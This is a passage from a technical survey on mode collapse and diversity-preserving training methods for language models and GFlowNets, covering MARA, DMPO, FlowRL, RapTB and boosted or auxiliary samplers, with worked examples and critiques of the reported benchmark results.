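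In a group with one each of A, B, C and D, the shares are 64.5%, 32.3%, 3.2% and 0, which match the proportional shares. But the algorithm maximises these shares as rewards instead of treating them as targets to match. C's advantage is 0.032 − 0.25, or −0.22, so training still removes C. For graded rewards and large groups, Jia and colleagues show that the objective approaches the logarithm of the average reward above the minimum. For a single prompt, the same policy maximises both this logarithm and the average reward.

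A rare correct answer gets no special protection either. With right-or-wrong rewards, let c be the probability of a correct answer. Jia and colleagues prove that the average update, before clipping, is the ordinary gradient of c multiplied by

[1 − (1 − c)^(G−1)] / c.

With groups of eight, this factor is close to 7 for a prompt the model almost never solves and 1 for a prompt it always solves. All answers to a prompt share the same factor, so it changes the speed of training on that prompt but not the direction. If each prompt had its own parameters and the steps were small, a rare correct answer would lose as much probability relative to more common correct answers, by the time the model reached a given accuracy, as it would without the factor. In a real model, prompts share parameters, and budgeting shifts more of the learning to hard prompts.

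On Qwen3-8B, adding budgeting to GRPO raised average accuracy over five mathematics and physics benchmarks from 59.9% to 66.5%. Adding it to five other training methods raised the average by 3.2 to 4.9 points, and on a smaller Llama model the gains were 2.9 to 5.8 points across all six methods. Removing GRPO's KL penalty changed the gain little. However, each setting had only one training run, and the AIME competition has only 30 problems, so a 10-point gain there is three problems. All the AIME scores correspond to whole numbers of problems out of 30, which is odd for the Qwen results because Jia and colleagues describe those as averages over eight answers.

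During training, entropy was mostly lower than in the matching run without budgeting, while accuracy rose. Higher accuracy therefore doesn't show that a method has kept more kinds of answer, and this method may well keep fewer.

### Equal probability above a threshold

GX-Chen and colleagues protect rare good answers more directly. They start from the target that a KL penalty creates and choose rewards that make it flat across all good outcomes. Their method, Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation (MARA), leaves rewards below a threshold τ unchanged. Any outcome x at or above τ receives

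R̄(x) = R(z) + β log[ref(z)/ref(x)],

where the anchor z is the good outcome in the batch that the reference model makes most likely. Suppose one correct answer has a reference probability of 30% and another has 2%, both earn 1, and β is 0.1. The common answer is the anchor and keeps its reward of 1, while the rare one receives 1 + 0.1 × log 15, or 1.27. At β = 0.001 it would receive only 1.0027, but the target would be just as flat. Putting R̄ into the formula for the optimum gives every good outcome the same weight:

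ref(x) exp(R̄(x)/β) = ref(z) exp(R(z)/β).

MARA therefore makes rare good answers more likely, which an ordinary KL penalty can't do when rewards are equal. But it doesn't make probability proportional to reward. In the four-outcome example, with a uniform reference model, β = 0.1, a threshold of 0.4 and A as the anchor, the target distribution gives A and B 50% each and C only 0.004%, close to D's 0.002%. Lowering the threshold to 0.05 gives A, B and C a third each. No threshold gives C a twentieth of A's share, as reward-proportional sampling would.

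Nearly every run with an ordinary KL penalty collapsed on the task of producing either 1 or 2, but many MARA runs produced the two numbers about equally often. GX-Chen and colleagues also trained Qwen3-1.7B on open-ended chat, using a learned reward model and a threshold set from each batch's highest rewards. On creative questions, a second reward model scored MARA's answers at 1.45 with the reverse KL penalty and 1.60 with the forward one, compared with 1.32 for GRPO. The average number of distinct kinds of answer was 4.1 with the reverse penalty and 4.6 with the forward one, compared with 4.0 for both GRPO and the untrained model. The standard errors were about 0.25, so only the forward version's gain in variety is at all convincing. All the trained models scored below the untrained one on a measure of how much the answers differed in meaning.

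For language models, the target gives each distinct accepted text the same probability, so a proof strategy with more accepted wordings still gets a larger total share. How natural a text is doesn't affect its target probability, so if the checker accepts a correct answer surrounded by gibberish, that text has the same target probability as a clean solution.

### The same molecule tasks, two baselines

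Sinha et al. and GX-Chen et al. both took two drug-design tasks, SYNTH and ALL-AMIDE, from the same earlier work. A small language model writes molecules, and the reward combines predicted binding, drug-likeness and whether a program can find a way to synthesise the molecule. ALL-AMIDE also restricts the types of chemical reaction allowed. Each group compared its own method with REINVENT, an established reinforcement-learning method. The table gives the number of unique molecules with a reward above the threshold.

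| Task and threshold | REINVENT, IPS study | IPS-GRPO | REINVENT, MARA study | MARA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SYNTH, 0.80 | 5,695 | 7,371 | 6,569 | 6,834 |
| SYNTH, 0.85 | 418 | 1,580 | 1,614 | 1,796 |
| ALL-AMIDE, 0.80 | 1 | 1,478 | 5,433 | 5,635 |
| ALL-AMIDE, 0.85 | 0 | 20 | 1,098 | 1,235 |

Differences between the baselines explain much of why IPS-GRPO's gains are so much larger than MARA's 4% to 12%. On ALL-AMIDE, REINVENT found one good molecule in Sinha and colleagues' study of IPS-GRPO and 5,433 in GX-Chen and colleagues' study of MARA. Sinha and colleagues allowed 5,000 reward evaluations, but GX-Chen and colleagues' REINVENT runs had found their first 100 good molecules after about 1,400, so something besides the budget must have differed between the set-ups. IPS-GRPO's gain from 1 to 1,478 molecules shows that it succeeded where that baseline failed, but doesn't measure how much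 the scaling contributes.

Sinha and colleagues also did not run plain GRPO on these tasks. They replaced REINVENT's learning rule with GRPO and added the scaling at the same time, and the scaling has no effect in a batch without repeated molecules. MARA's smaller gains are easier to interpret because only the rewards changed, although two of the four gains are not statistically significant. MARA's molecules were also no more varied in overall structure.

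### Choosing how to measure the distance

The remaining methods keep a fixed target and change how training measures the policy's distance from it. Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues (2025), in *Whatever Remains Must Be True*, use the filtered model (the base model without its wrong answers) as the target. They measure the distance with an *α-divergence*, a family of measures that runs from forward KL at α = 0 to reverse KL as α approaches 1. With q for the target and p for the policy, each sampled answer receives the reward

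min[(q(x)/p(x))^(1−α) − 1, M],

where the cap M limits the noise from very large ratios. The algorithm then subtracts the average of the other samples' rewards and applies an ordinary policy-gradient update.

In Dymetman's five-output example, suppose the policy has drifted to 5%, 70% and 24% on the three correct outputs, with 1% on wrong ones. The rewards before capping are then:

| Output | Target | Policy | α = 0 | α = 0.5 | α = 0.99 |
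|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First correct | 20% | 5% | +3.00 | +1.00 | +0.014 |
| Second correct | 44% | 70% | −0.37 | −0.21 | −0.005 |
| Third correct | 36% | 24% | +0.50 | +0.22 | +0.004 |
| Wrong | 0 | 1% | −1 | −1 | −1 |

At α = 0.99, the three correct outputs get almost the same reward, and training resembles plain reward maximisation with right-or-wrong rewards. At α = 0, the first output is too rare and gets a large reward, while the second is too common and gets a negative one. The average push on an output's logit is then q − p, the same form as in inverse probability scaling. Unlike inverse probability scaling, this method doesn't have to count repeated outcomes, because a language model can compute the probability of its own text. But it needs an estimate of how often the base model solves each problem, which is hard to get for problems it almost never solves.

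The test used Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs. Kruszewski and colleagues compared pass@1, the chance that a single proof attempt succeeds, with pass@256, the chance that at least one of 256 does. Low values of α gave the highest pass@256 of all the methods they compared, and high values gave the highest pass@1. Other methods also reached combinations of the two that no method beat on both, so α mostly lets a developer choose between reliability and coverage. Pass@256 suits this question because a proof strategy that succeeds once in 200 attempts barely affects pass@1 but can determine whether the model solves a theorem. However, all correct proofs earn the same reward, so the test doesn't cover partial successes.

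### Other losses for trajectory balance

Fawkes and Hartford apply the same family of divergences to GFlowNets. They replace the squared residual with a loss that treats excess and missing probability differently:

L(δ) = [exp((α − 1)δ) − 1]/(α − 1)² − δ/(α − 1).

As α approaches 1, this becomes δ²/2, the usual trajectory balance loss apart from the factor of one half. They prove that the average on-policy gradient matches the chosen divergence's and that the loss has the same minimum on off-policy samples that cover the target. The loss is therefore zero only when C has its target share, whatever α is. How strongly a run that ends in C corrects its probability depends on the slope of the loss:

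| C's probability | Residual | α = 0 | α = 0.5 | α = 1 | α = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | +2.05 | +0.87 | +1.28 | +2.05 | +6.75 |
| 0.01% | −5.78 | −322 | −34 | −5.78 | −1.00 |

A positive slope lowers C's probability and a negative one raises it. When C is nearly lost, a run that ends in C produces a correction 56 times as strong at α = 0 as under the standard loss. Averaged over on-policy runs, the upward correction stays at about 0.03 as C becomes rarer. But few runs end in C, so the corrections are large and infrequent. The α = 0 loss is also slower to remove worthless outcomes, because its slope never exceeds 1 and it therefore corrects excess probability only weakly.

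On a grid with four modes, the losses at α = 0 and 0.5 found all four modes faster than standard trajectory balance did, while the loss at α = 2 got stuck on the first mode it found. Fawkes and Hartford also trained SynFlowNet, which builds molecules through known reactions, and had to keep α close to 1 for stable training. An α of 0.75 gave more varied molecules than standard trajectory balance, and 1.2 led to mode collapse. Starting at 0.75 and raising α to 1.2 during training gave the best mix of variety and reward. They also trained an image generator to produce only even handwritten digits. Standard trajectory balance produced too many 0s and 6s, and other losses in the family spread the digits more evenly.

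The language-model experiments trained several models with 3 to 14 billion parameters on mathematics problems, using answers from a version of the policy 50 steps old. Lower values of α again gave higher entropy but somewhat lower reward. These experiments needed a modified loss because exp(R/β) can reach e²⁰⁰ when β is 0.005. The modified loss multiplies the residual by β before applying the formula. If a correct answer is 100 times too rare, its residual is −4.6, which becomes −0.023 at that β. The curve is almost straight over so small a range, so changing α makes little difference for this answer. The modification needed for language models therefore removes much of the extra help for rare correct answers.

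### Matching shares within a group

*Beyond Mode Collapse* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) approximates forward KL using only the answers in a sampled group. Its method, Distribution-Matching Policy Optimization (DMPO), gives each answer a target share proportional to exp(R/T), where the temperature T is usually near 1. It then compares this target with the answer's share under the policy and adds the mean squared difference, multiplied by a weight λ, to the GRPO loss.

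With T = 1 and a group containing one each of A, B, C and D, the target shares are 42.4%, 25.7%, 16.4% and 15.6%. If the policy's shares are all 25%, the matching term pushes A and B up and C and D down. The targets for C and D are almost the same because the term weights rewards exponentially. The GRPO part of the loss pushes towards A alone, so the combined optimum depends on λ.

Li and colleagues calculate the policy's share from the average log-probability per token, rather than the probability of the whole answer, to avoid favouring short answers. Suppose two answers each have 400 tokens, with typical token probabilities of 90% in one and 80% in the other. The first answer is about 3 × 10²⁰ times as likely as the second, but the policy's shares are 53% and 47%. Shares that match the target are therefore a poor guide to how often the model produces each answer.

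Li and colleagues state that as λ grows and the matching loss goes to zero, the policy samples answers in proportion to exp(R/T). This doesn't follow from matching per-token averages. If two 400-token answers have rewards 0.1 apart, a perfect match at T = 1 makes the better answer as a whole e⁴⁰ (about 10¹⁷) times as likely as the other. Equally good answers of the same length would become equally likely, so the matching term can protect them, but only if they appear in a group.

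DMPO and GRPO were tested on ten hard optimisation problems, such as finding a short route through a set of cities. Each solution was scored relative to one from a standard heuristic program, and invalid solutions scored zero. DMPO averaged 43.9% and GRPO 40.1% when the problems were written as text, and 43.1% and 38.4% when they were shown as images. On six mathematics benchmarks, DMPO's average accuracy was 44.5%, two percentage points above GRPO's.

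With the matching term alone, the score on the image problems was 38.5%, almost the same as GRPO's, so the benefit seems to come from the combination. The test comparing squared error with another divergence is unreliable, because its table lists the full method's score on the text problems but GRPO's score on the image problems. DMPO had lower entropy than GRPO during training. The scores don't measure how many kinds of solution the model can still produce, though Li and colleagues treat better solutions as evidence of wider exploration.

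### Effects on three kinds of outcome

The table describes each method's optimum, with the main practical exceptions. For f-trajectory balance, it assumes a target proportional to reward.

| Method | Low-reward mode such as C | Rare answer as good as the best | Worthless outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inverse probability scaling | Proportional share, but lost if groups are small | Raised to an equal share | Removed |
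| Reward budgeting | Removed | No protection | Removed |
| MARA, small β | Equal share above the threshold, almost nothing below it | Raised to an equal share | Almost removed |
| α-divergence training | Not applicable, since answers are right or wrong | Kept at its relative probability in the base model | Removed, but less thoroughly at low α |
| f-trajectory balance | Proportional share | Raised to an equal share | Reduced to the share set by the reward floor |
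| DMPO | Treated almost like a worthless outcome | Raised by the matching term if it appears in the group | Lowered, with the final share depending on λ |

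## How GFlowNets still lose modes

Trajectory balance gives C its 3.2% only if the balance condition holds on every trajectory, and training corrects errors only on the trajectories it samples. A GFlowNet can therefore lose an outcome that belongs to its target. The training loss may give no warning, as in the earlier example of a GFlowNet trained only on A and B. The same can happen in on-policy training. Suppose A and B are close to their correct shares while C becomes rarer:

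| C's probability | Squared residual of a run that ends in C | C's contribution to the average on-policy loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.4 | 0.014 |
| 0.01% | 33 | 0.0033 |
| 0.0001% | 108 | 0.0001 |

The error on C grows, but so few runs end in C that the average loss falls. *Boosted GFlowNets* states more generally that once training has fitted the easily reached trajectories, the remaining loss is the error on the hard ones multiplied by how often training visits them. Researchers therefore compare the sampler with a known target on small problems and count distinct good outcomes on large ones.

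### Regions that training never visits

Malek, Laajil and colleagues (2026), in *Loss-Guided Auxiliary Agents for Overcoming Mode Collapse in GFlowNets*, show the problem on a chain of 100 states. At each state the sampler either stops or moves to the next. Stopping at the first or last state earns 101, and stopping anywhere else earns 1, so a correct sampler stops at each end in about 34% of trajectories. At the start of training the sampler makes each choice with 50% probability, so a trajectory reaches the last state with a probability of about 10⁻³⁰. On-policy training took about 190,000 trajectories to find that state and had not converged after 200,000. Adding random steps or raising the sampling temperature didn't solve the problem.

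At those odds, training would never have reached the last state by chance alone. It probably got there because the 98 middle states have small rewards, which add up to a third of the target, so training gradually spread its runs along the chain. These low-reward states are the only route to the second high-reward one.

The same researchers tested grids with a high-reward region near each corner. They report the average error per cell. Multiplying it by the number of cells and halving the result gives the *total variation distance*, the share of probability that is in the wrong place:

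| Grid | On-policy trajectory balance | Novelty-seeking second sampler | Loss-guided second sampler |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 × 32 | 75% | 3.3% | 2.7% |
| 128 × 128 | 75% | 5.8% | 6.8% |
| 4 × 4 × 4 × 4 | 1.4% | 2.2% | 1.4% |
| 16 × 16 × 16 × 16 | 94% | 7.0% | 7.0% |

A sampler that fits one region perfectly and misses the others would score 75% with four regions and 94% with sixteen. On the large grids, on-policy training therefore almost certainly stayed in the first corner it found. This did not happen on the smallest grid, where the corners are close together.

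The loss-guided method trains a second GFlowNet whose reward is R plus λ times the main sampler's loss on the same trajectory. The main sampler then learns from both samplers' trajectories. Suppose the main sampler now reaches C in only 0.01% of its runs, and λ is set so that λ times its large loss on C equals 1. The second sampler's rewards are then about 1 for A, 0.5 for B and 1.05 for C, so it is trained to visit C in about 41% of its runs. As the main sampler's loss on C shrinks, so does the extra reward for visiting C.

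This helps only after some run has reached C, or an outcome similar enough for the network to generalise from, because a trajectory's loss can't be measured until a sampler produces it. In an earlier version of the same paper, Malek, Sharma and Lahlou (2025) name another limitation, which is that the second sampler's reward depends on the whole trajectory, whereas standard GFlowNet theory assumes that rewards depend only on the outcome.

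In a harder test, the samplers wrote strings of brackets, and a string was valid if every bracket had a partner. The researchers drew 16,000 strings and counted the different valid ones:

| Length | Valid strings that exist | Trajectory balance | Loss-guided |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1,430 | 23 | 1,425 |
| 24 | 208,012 | 15,309 | 7,770 |
| 32 | 35 million | 23 | 7,805 |
| 48 | 1.3 trillion | 54 | 7,553 |

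Trajectory balance's apparent win at length 24 probably comes from an uneven comparison. The loss-guided counts stay just below 8,000 at every length from 24 upwards, as they would if only half of the 16,000 strings came from the main sampler. If so, both methods were close to perfect at length 24, where an ideal sampler would produce about 15,400 different strings in 16,000 attempts and about 7,850 in 8,000. It is harder to explain why trajectory balance succeeded at length 24 and failed at length 16.

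The advantage was less clear when the researchers inferred networks of links between variables, where the three methods' results mostly fell within each other's spread over three runs.

### Steering the search away from what is already covered

*Avoid What You Know* (Dall'Antonia, da Silva and colleagues, 2026) introduced Adaptive Complementary Exploration (ACE), which also trains a second sampler but gives it a sharper rule. ACE estimates the main sampler's flow to each outcome, Z p(x), and compares it with αR(x). It trains the second sampler to give zero probability to outcomes where the flow is at least αR(x), and to sample the rest in proportion to R(x) raised to a power β.

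If the main sampler has fitted A and B and nearly lost C, the second sampler's target is C alone. ACE weights the two samplers' losses by their estimated total rewards, so C's influence on the main sampler's training depends on β. With β = 1, the second sampler's runs have a weight of 0.05/1.55, or 3.2%, which is C's proportional share. With β = 0.25, the value used on most tasks, the weight rises to 24%.

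The researchers set α to 0.2 or 0.3. At 0.2, the second sampler stops targeting C once C reaches a fifth of its proper share, about 0.65%, and ordinary training has to raise C to its full share. ACE is therefore better at recovering lost outcomes than at keeping them at an exact share.

The paper also proves that if both samplers have collapsed onto the same outcomes, the average gradient pushes the second sampler towards the other outcomes. This push is only as large as the gradient of the probability that the second sampler still gives those outcomes. With a softmax policy, that gradient shrinks to zero as the probability does, so escaping a complete collapse still depends on random steps.

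*Boosted GFlowNets* trains a series of samplers instead of searching for missing outcomes. After training one GFlowNet, the method freezes it, estimates how much of each outcome's reward it accounts for, and trains the next GFlowNet on what remains. If the first sampler covers only A and B, its Z is 1.5. The remaining reward is zero for A and B and 0.05 for C, so the second sampler's Z is 0.05. To draw an outcome, the method picks a sampler with probability proportional to its Z. It picks the second sampler 3.2% of the time, so C is again sampled in proportion to its reward. If nothing remains to learn, the new sampler's Z goes to zero and the method never picks it.

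The researchers tested this on a 31 × 31 grid, where each run takes 30 steps from the centre. These are the final errors without random exploration, converted in the same way as before (on the assumption that the paper also reports averages per cell):

| Target | One GFlowNet | Two | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two rings | 82% | 12% | 17% |
| Two crescents | 48% | 9% | 10% |
| Eight separate peaks | 86% | 77% | 62% |

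One added sampler was enough for the rings and crescents, but on the eight peaks even three added samplers left most of the probability in the wrong places. For a single GFlowNet on the rings, raising the noise setting (apparently the share of random steps) from 0 to 0.5 hardly changed the error. A random walk of 30 steps rarely reaches the outer ring.

The peptide results vary more between runs. The researchers counted different short protein sequences with a predicted antimicrobial activity of at least 94%, over five runs per setting. Without exploration noise, a single GFlowNet found 33 on average and a pair found 2,672. The pair's standard deviation was 5,870, so a few lucky runs must account for most of its average. With noise at 0.3, the single GFlowNet averaged 4,958 and the pair averaged 59,787.

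Those figures are for the version that trains the new sampler directly on the remaining reward. The other version requires the old and new flows to add up to the full reward, and at the same noise setting it found only 163 sequences, far fewer than a single GFlowNet did. The paper's claim that boosting found more in every condition is therefore too broad.

### Reinforcing only what is too rare

A second sampler takes more computing time and adds its own settings. Dall'Antonia and colleagues seek a similar effect with a single policy by using a gradient term that standard GFlowNet training omits because it steers the policy away from trajectories with large errors. They reverse the term's sign, which makes those trajectories more likely, so the policy trains on them more often.

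Applying the reversed term to all errors causes a new failure. An outcome that is already too common also has a large error, so training makes it even more common. In the researchers' example, two trajectories have probabilities of 25% and 75% and residuals of +3 and −1. The ordinary correction contributes −6 for the first trajectory and +2 for the second, while the reversed term contributes +6 and −2. The two terms cancel for each trajectory, so training stops with the first at 25%, although its correct share is only 0.6%.

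Their method, Negative Reinforce Dynamics, therefore adds the reversed term only where the residual is negative, meaning that the trajectory is too rare. In the four-outcome example, with D forbidden and A twice as likely as B, the pushes on C's logit are:

| C's probability | Trajectory balance | With the added term |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | −0.86 | −0.88 |
| 1% | +0.024 | +0.037 |
| 0.01% | +0.0012 | +0.0045 |

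The term has little effect when C is near its target and almost quadruples the push when C is nearly lost. The researchers prove that, for a policy with one logit per trajectory and exact averages, the only balanced state is still the correct one. But the push still shrinks with C's probability, so the method speeds up the recovery of rare outcomes but can't discover missing ones by itself.

On a version of the two-ring task with 10% random steps, the final total variation distance was 11%, compared with 64% for trajectory balance. The outer ring holds about 80% of the reward there, so trajectory balance must have left most of it uncovered. On a peptide task with a cutoff of 95%, the numbers of different qualifying sequences were:

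| Method | Different peptides found |
|---|---|
| Negative Reinforce Dynamics | 11,637 |
| ACE | 2,674 |
| Adaptive Teacher, an earlier loss-guided second sampler | 218 |
| Trajectory balance | 111 |
| Novelty-seeking second sampler | 81 |

These are geometric means over four runs, so one lucky run inflates them less than it would an ordinary average. ACE still did best in one of the four runs. It also found higher-reward outcomes on all four sequence tasks with more than two symbols, and plain trajectory balance was slightly ahead on two tasks that involved filling a bag with items. All qualifying peptides have the same reward, so the counts measure how widely a method searches, not whether it keeps an outcome with a twentieth of the highest reward.

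### Openings, lengths and replay in language models

Training language models as GFlowNets adds further problems, because a text is a long series of choices with one reward at the end. *Rooted Absorbed Prefix Trajectory Balance with Submodular Replay for GFlowNet Training* (Wang, Lu and Wang, 2026) describes two symptoms. In *prefix collapse*, the model's outputs begin with nearly the same tokens, though they end differently. In *length bias*, the outputs are systematically too short or too long.

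One cause of mode loss is weak credit assignment to early tokens. Trajectory balance computes a single residual for the whole text and uses it to adjust every token, so the residual doesn't distinguish a bad opening from a good opening with a bad ending. A few high-reward texts then dominate the updates, and the openings they share become more probable each time. The other cause is a replay buffer that favours high-reward texts. It fills with near-copies of early successes, and training on them makes the model produce more texts like them.

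An older remedy, subtrajectory balance, compares every pair of positions in a text, which provides many more learning signals. It treats each position as a place where the text could have ended. The model can then reduce the loss by changing its probability of stopping, without improving its choice of words. On an arithmetic task, this method drove the log-probability of stopping at the end of an answer down to about −80, so the model almost never stopped on its own.

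Wang and colleagues propose RapTB, which keeps the trajectory balance loss and adds one comparison for each opening, always measured from the start of the text. It estimates an opening's value by blending the highest score with a smoothed total of the scores along the rest of the same text. This estimate slightly distorts the target, but the distortion shrinks as the added loss is given less weight. A separate replay rule, SubM, fills the buffer with texts that score well, differ from each other and cover a range of lengths.

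The arithmetic task allows an unusually clear test. A language model with a billion parameters writes expressions from digits and operators, and an expression is correct if it equals 24. There are about 6,400 solutions, and the researchers could list them all. They also tried an "oracle" buffer that draws from the complete list. The table gives the share of all solutions that appeared in the trained model's samples, with accuracy in brackets:

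| Replay buffer | Trajectory balance | Subtrajectory balance | RapTB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favours high reward | 0.1% (100%) | 5.1% (23%) | 3.9% (99%) |
| SubM | 10.0% (99.6%) | 5.2% (6%) | 20.9% (99%) |
| Oracle | 81.2% (92%) | 0.6% (0.6%) | 81.6% (95%) |

With the ordinary buffer, trajectory balance always gave correct answers but found only about five solutions. Changing only the buffer raised the number of solutions to 642, and using the complete list raised it to 5,198. RapTB's advantage nearly disappears in the last row, so its main benefit seems to be making better use of incomplete data. PPO and GRPO each found one solution, but their accuracies of 0.3% and 0.2% show that they had barely learned the task, so their results are evidence of failed exploration rather than of narrowing after success.

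In a second task, the model completed molecules from a given core. With trajectory balance, its completions averaged 3.1 tokens out of a possible 10. About a tenth of the valid molecules reached seven tokens, and 41% of those began with the same seven tokens. With RapTB, half of the valid molecules reached seven tokens, and 13% of those began with the same seven.

Adding SubM to plain trajectory balance raised the average length to 6.6 tokens and the mean quality score from 0.72 to 0.84, the same score as RapTB with SubM. The target was the same throughout, so the very short completions can't have been the result of sampling in proportion to the reward. For molecules too, the replay buffer mattered more than the loss.

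### Errors in Z and noisy rewards

An error in Z affects every outcome. If the learned Z is twice its true value, every residual rises by log 2, or 0.69. Suppose C is at 2%, below its share of 3.2%. Its residual would be −0.48 with the correct Z, but it becomes +0.22, so a run that ends in C lowers C's probability instead of raising it. As described earlier, such an error cancels in the average on-policy update but not in the off-policy one. It still adds noise in small on-policy batches.

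A sampler that has lost modes also underestimates Z. In Dall'Antonia and colleagues' equations, the learned log Z settles below its true value by an amount equal to the reverse KL divergence between sampler and target. A sampler confined to one of four equal modes therefore estimates Z at a quarter of its true value, yet the balance condition still holds on the trajectories it samples. A sudden rise in the estimate late in training is a useful sign that the sampler has found a new mode.

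Contrastive methods remove Z by comparing trajectories. Their loss is the squared difference between two residuals, (δ₁ − δ₂)², so log Z cancels. For A and C, training matches log[p(C)/p(A)] to log 0.05. The batch estimate used for language models does nearly the same, because the average squared difference over all pairs in a group is twice the group's variance.

Dall'Antonia and colleagues report that Stable-GFlowNet, a contrastive method for language models, links mode collapse to variance in the estimate of Z and finds that removing Z makes samples more diverse. In their own tests, an earlier contrastive loss found 107 peptides and trajectory balance found 111. These results are compatible because removing Z fixes an instability, which matters most when every prompt has a different Z, but doesn't make the sampler explore anywhere new. If all the runs in a group take the same path to A,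 their contrastive loss is zero, however overrepresented A is.

When rewards are noisy, a GFlowNet trained with the squared trajectory balance loss does not learn to sample in proportion to the average reward. For an outcome x with one path, the loss is smallest when log[Z p(x)] equals the average of log R(x), so the GFlowNet samples x in proportion to the geometric mean of its reward, which is lower than the average. Malek, Sharma and Lahlou's remark that a GFlowNet with a random reward should learn to sample in proportion to the average reward therefore does not hold for this loss.

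Suppose an action succeeds in 5% of attempts and earns 1, and each failure earns a floor reward of 0.001. The average reward is 0.051, but training on the logarithm of each reward weights the action by the geometric mean, 0.0014, which is about a thirty-sixth of the weight it should have. A very low floor increases this error, and averaging several rewards before taking the logarithm reduces it.

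Noise can also cause a loss-guided second sampler to keep returning to an outcome where there is nothing left to learn. In this example, the squared residual averages 2.3 even after the main sampler has converged, because no single probability can match both scores.

### Objective, exploration or approximation

The oracle buffer, which contains every solution, helps identify why a method fails. It raised trajectory balance from 0.1% of the solutions to 81% without any change to the loss or the model, so trajectory balance had failed with the ordinary buffer because of poor exploration. Subtrajectory balance failed even with the oracle buffer, which suggests that its objective is the problem. The 8% of wrong answers that remained under trajectory balance with the oracle buffer reflect the model's limits or unfinished training. FlowRL's poor recovery of valid answers on HypoSpace could have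 any of these causes, and testing it with complete data would show which.

Reward maximisers have the same exploration problem. Malek and colleagues note that a reinforcement-learning agent that doesn't explore settles for what it found first. Limited models affect both kinds of training, as Dymetman showed with a policy that could see only one symbol. Errors in Z have no close equivalent in reward maximisation, where a wrong constant baseline only adds noise. Random rewards are also less of a problem there, because the objective uses the ordinary average of the rewards.

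Under plain reward maximisation, the best policy gives mode C no probability, so even complete data can't prevent its loss. If a GFlowNet loses C, that is an error that further samples can correct.

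## Results in language-model reasoning

Early work on GFlowNets used molecules and grids, where a run takes a few dozen steps. A language model writes hundreds or thousands of tokens when reasoning about a mathematics problem, and the methods that work at this length change both the target and the loss. These methods often perform well, but it is less clear that the gains come from matching a distribution.

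In 2024, Edward Hu, Moksh Jain and colleagues treated the reasoning between a question and its answer as hidden text. They trained a language model to sample each line of reasoning in proportion to its reward, which was the probability that the original model assigned to that reasoning together with the known answer.

A year later, Fangxu Yu, Lai Jiang and colleagues introduced Flow of Reasoning, which applies trajectory balance to puzzles with several solutions. It learns a single value of Z for all prompts, although each prompt has its own. This seems to have hurt its performance on mathematics problems. *GFlowRL* reports an average accuracy of 29.5% for Flow of Reasoning with a 7-billion-parameter model, compared with 23.0% for the untrained model and 32.5% for GRPO.

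### FlowRL's target

Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *FlowRL*, adapted trajectory balance to answers of up to 8,192 tokens. For an answer y of L tokens, their loss is

w · (log Z + (1/L) log[p(y)/ref(y)] − 15 r̂)².

Here r̂ is the answer's normalised reward, the same quantity as GRPO's advantage. A small three-layer network predicts log Z from the language model's internal representation of the prompt. The weight w is the ratio of the answer's current probability to its probability when it was generated, limited to a narrow range around 1. It corrects for answers that come from a slightly older version of the policy.

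Leaving out the length L for now, the policy with zero loss is

p(y) ∝ ref(y) exp(15 r̂).

FlowRL's target is that of a KL penalty with a strength of 1/15, or about 0.067, applied to normalised rewards. It is therefore not reward-proportional, although Zhu and colleagues describe their objective as sampling answers "in proportion to their rewards". If four answers in a group of eight are correct, their normalised rewards are +1 and the others' are −1, so the target multiplies the odds of a correct answer over a wrong one by e³⁰, or about 10¹³. In a group with one each of A, B, C and D, and a reference model that favours none of them, C earns a twentieth of the best reward, but its share would be only about 5 × 10⁻¹⁶ of A's and about six times D's, which makes it practically absent from the target.

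As with other reverse-KL penalties, the target can keep a rare correct answer but doesn't raise its share among correct ones.

### What length normalisation does to the update

Dividing by L was necessary for stability. When Zhu and colleagues removed the division, the average answer shrank from 1,827 tokens at step 10, when the gradient norm was 4.6 million, to nine tokens at step 50. But the division also changes the target. *GFlowRL*, whose loss uses the same normalisation, explains in an appendix that when all answers have the same length, the exponent is multiplied by that length. For 1,000-token answers, the factor of e³⁰ becomes e³⁰⁰⁰⁰. No policy can get close to this factor, because the probability of a correct answer can't exceed 1.

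Since training never arrives at the optimum, the direction of the updates matters more. Apart from w and constant factors, the loss pushes up an answer's average log-probability per token by

15 r̂ − log Z − (1/L) log[p(y)/ref(y)].

The first term is GRPO's advantage multiplied by 15, and log Z is the same for every answer to the prompt. Only the last term differs between a correct answer that has become rare and one that has become common.

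In a group of eight answers where two are correct and each of those is 1,000 tokens long, 15 r̂ is 26 for both. If training has made the first e⁵⁰ times as likely as it was in the reference model and the second e⁵⁰ times less likely, then with log Z at 0 the pushes are 25.95 and 26.05. The second answer's push is only 0.4% stronger, even though it has fallen behind by a factor of about 10⁴³. Without length normalisation the pushes would be −24 and +76, so training would lower the first answer's probability and raise the second's.

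Zhu and colleagues prove the link between trajectory balance and reverse KL again, but only for the loss without length normalisation. By the calculation above, the length-normalised loss they trained with behaves much like GRPO, with a different treatment of old samples and a very weak pull towards the reference model.

Their comparison of different multipliers also suggests that breadth is not the source of FlowRL's higher accuracy. With the 7-billion-parameter model, average accuracy was 31.3% with a multiplier of 5, 34.4% with 10, 35.6% with 15 and 35.1% with 30. A smaller multiplier gives a broader target, and the broadest target scored worst, slightly below GRPO. This evidence is not conclusive, because a broader target also leaves more probability on wrong answers.

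### Accuracy gains over GRPO and PPO

Zhu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 base models with 7 and 32 billion parameters on mathematics and tested them on six benchmarks. For programming, they trained a 7-billion-parameter model that had already learned from the outputs of DeepSeek-R1, a stronger reasoning model. LiveCodeBench is a set of programming problems, and Codeforces is a competition site that gives participants a chess-like rating. REINFORCE++ is a recent variant of REINFORCE. Accuracy is the average over 16 answers per problem.

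| Method | Mathematics, 7B | Mathematics, 32B | LiveCodeBench | Codeforces rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 23.0% | 22.7% | 30.7% | 887 |
| REINFORCE++ | 31.5% | 27.1% | 30.5% | 1,208 |
| PPO | 32.0% | 43.3% | 35.1% | 1,403 |
| GRPO | 32.5% | 38.3% | 32.8% | 1,314 |
| FlowRL | 35.6% | 48.4% | 37.4% | 1,549 |

The abstract gives improvements of 10.0% over GRPO and 5.1% over PPO. These figures are percentage points and apply only to the 32-billion-parameter model. With the smaller model, the gains are 3.2 points over GRPO and 3.7 over PPO.

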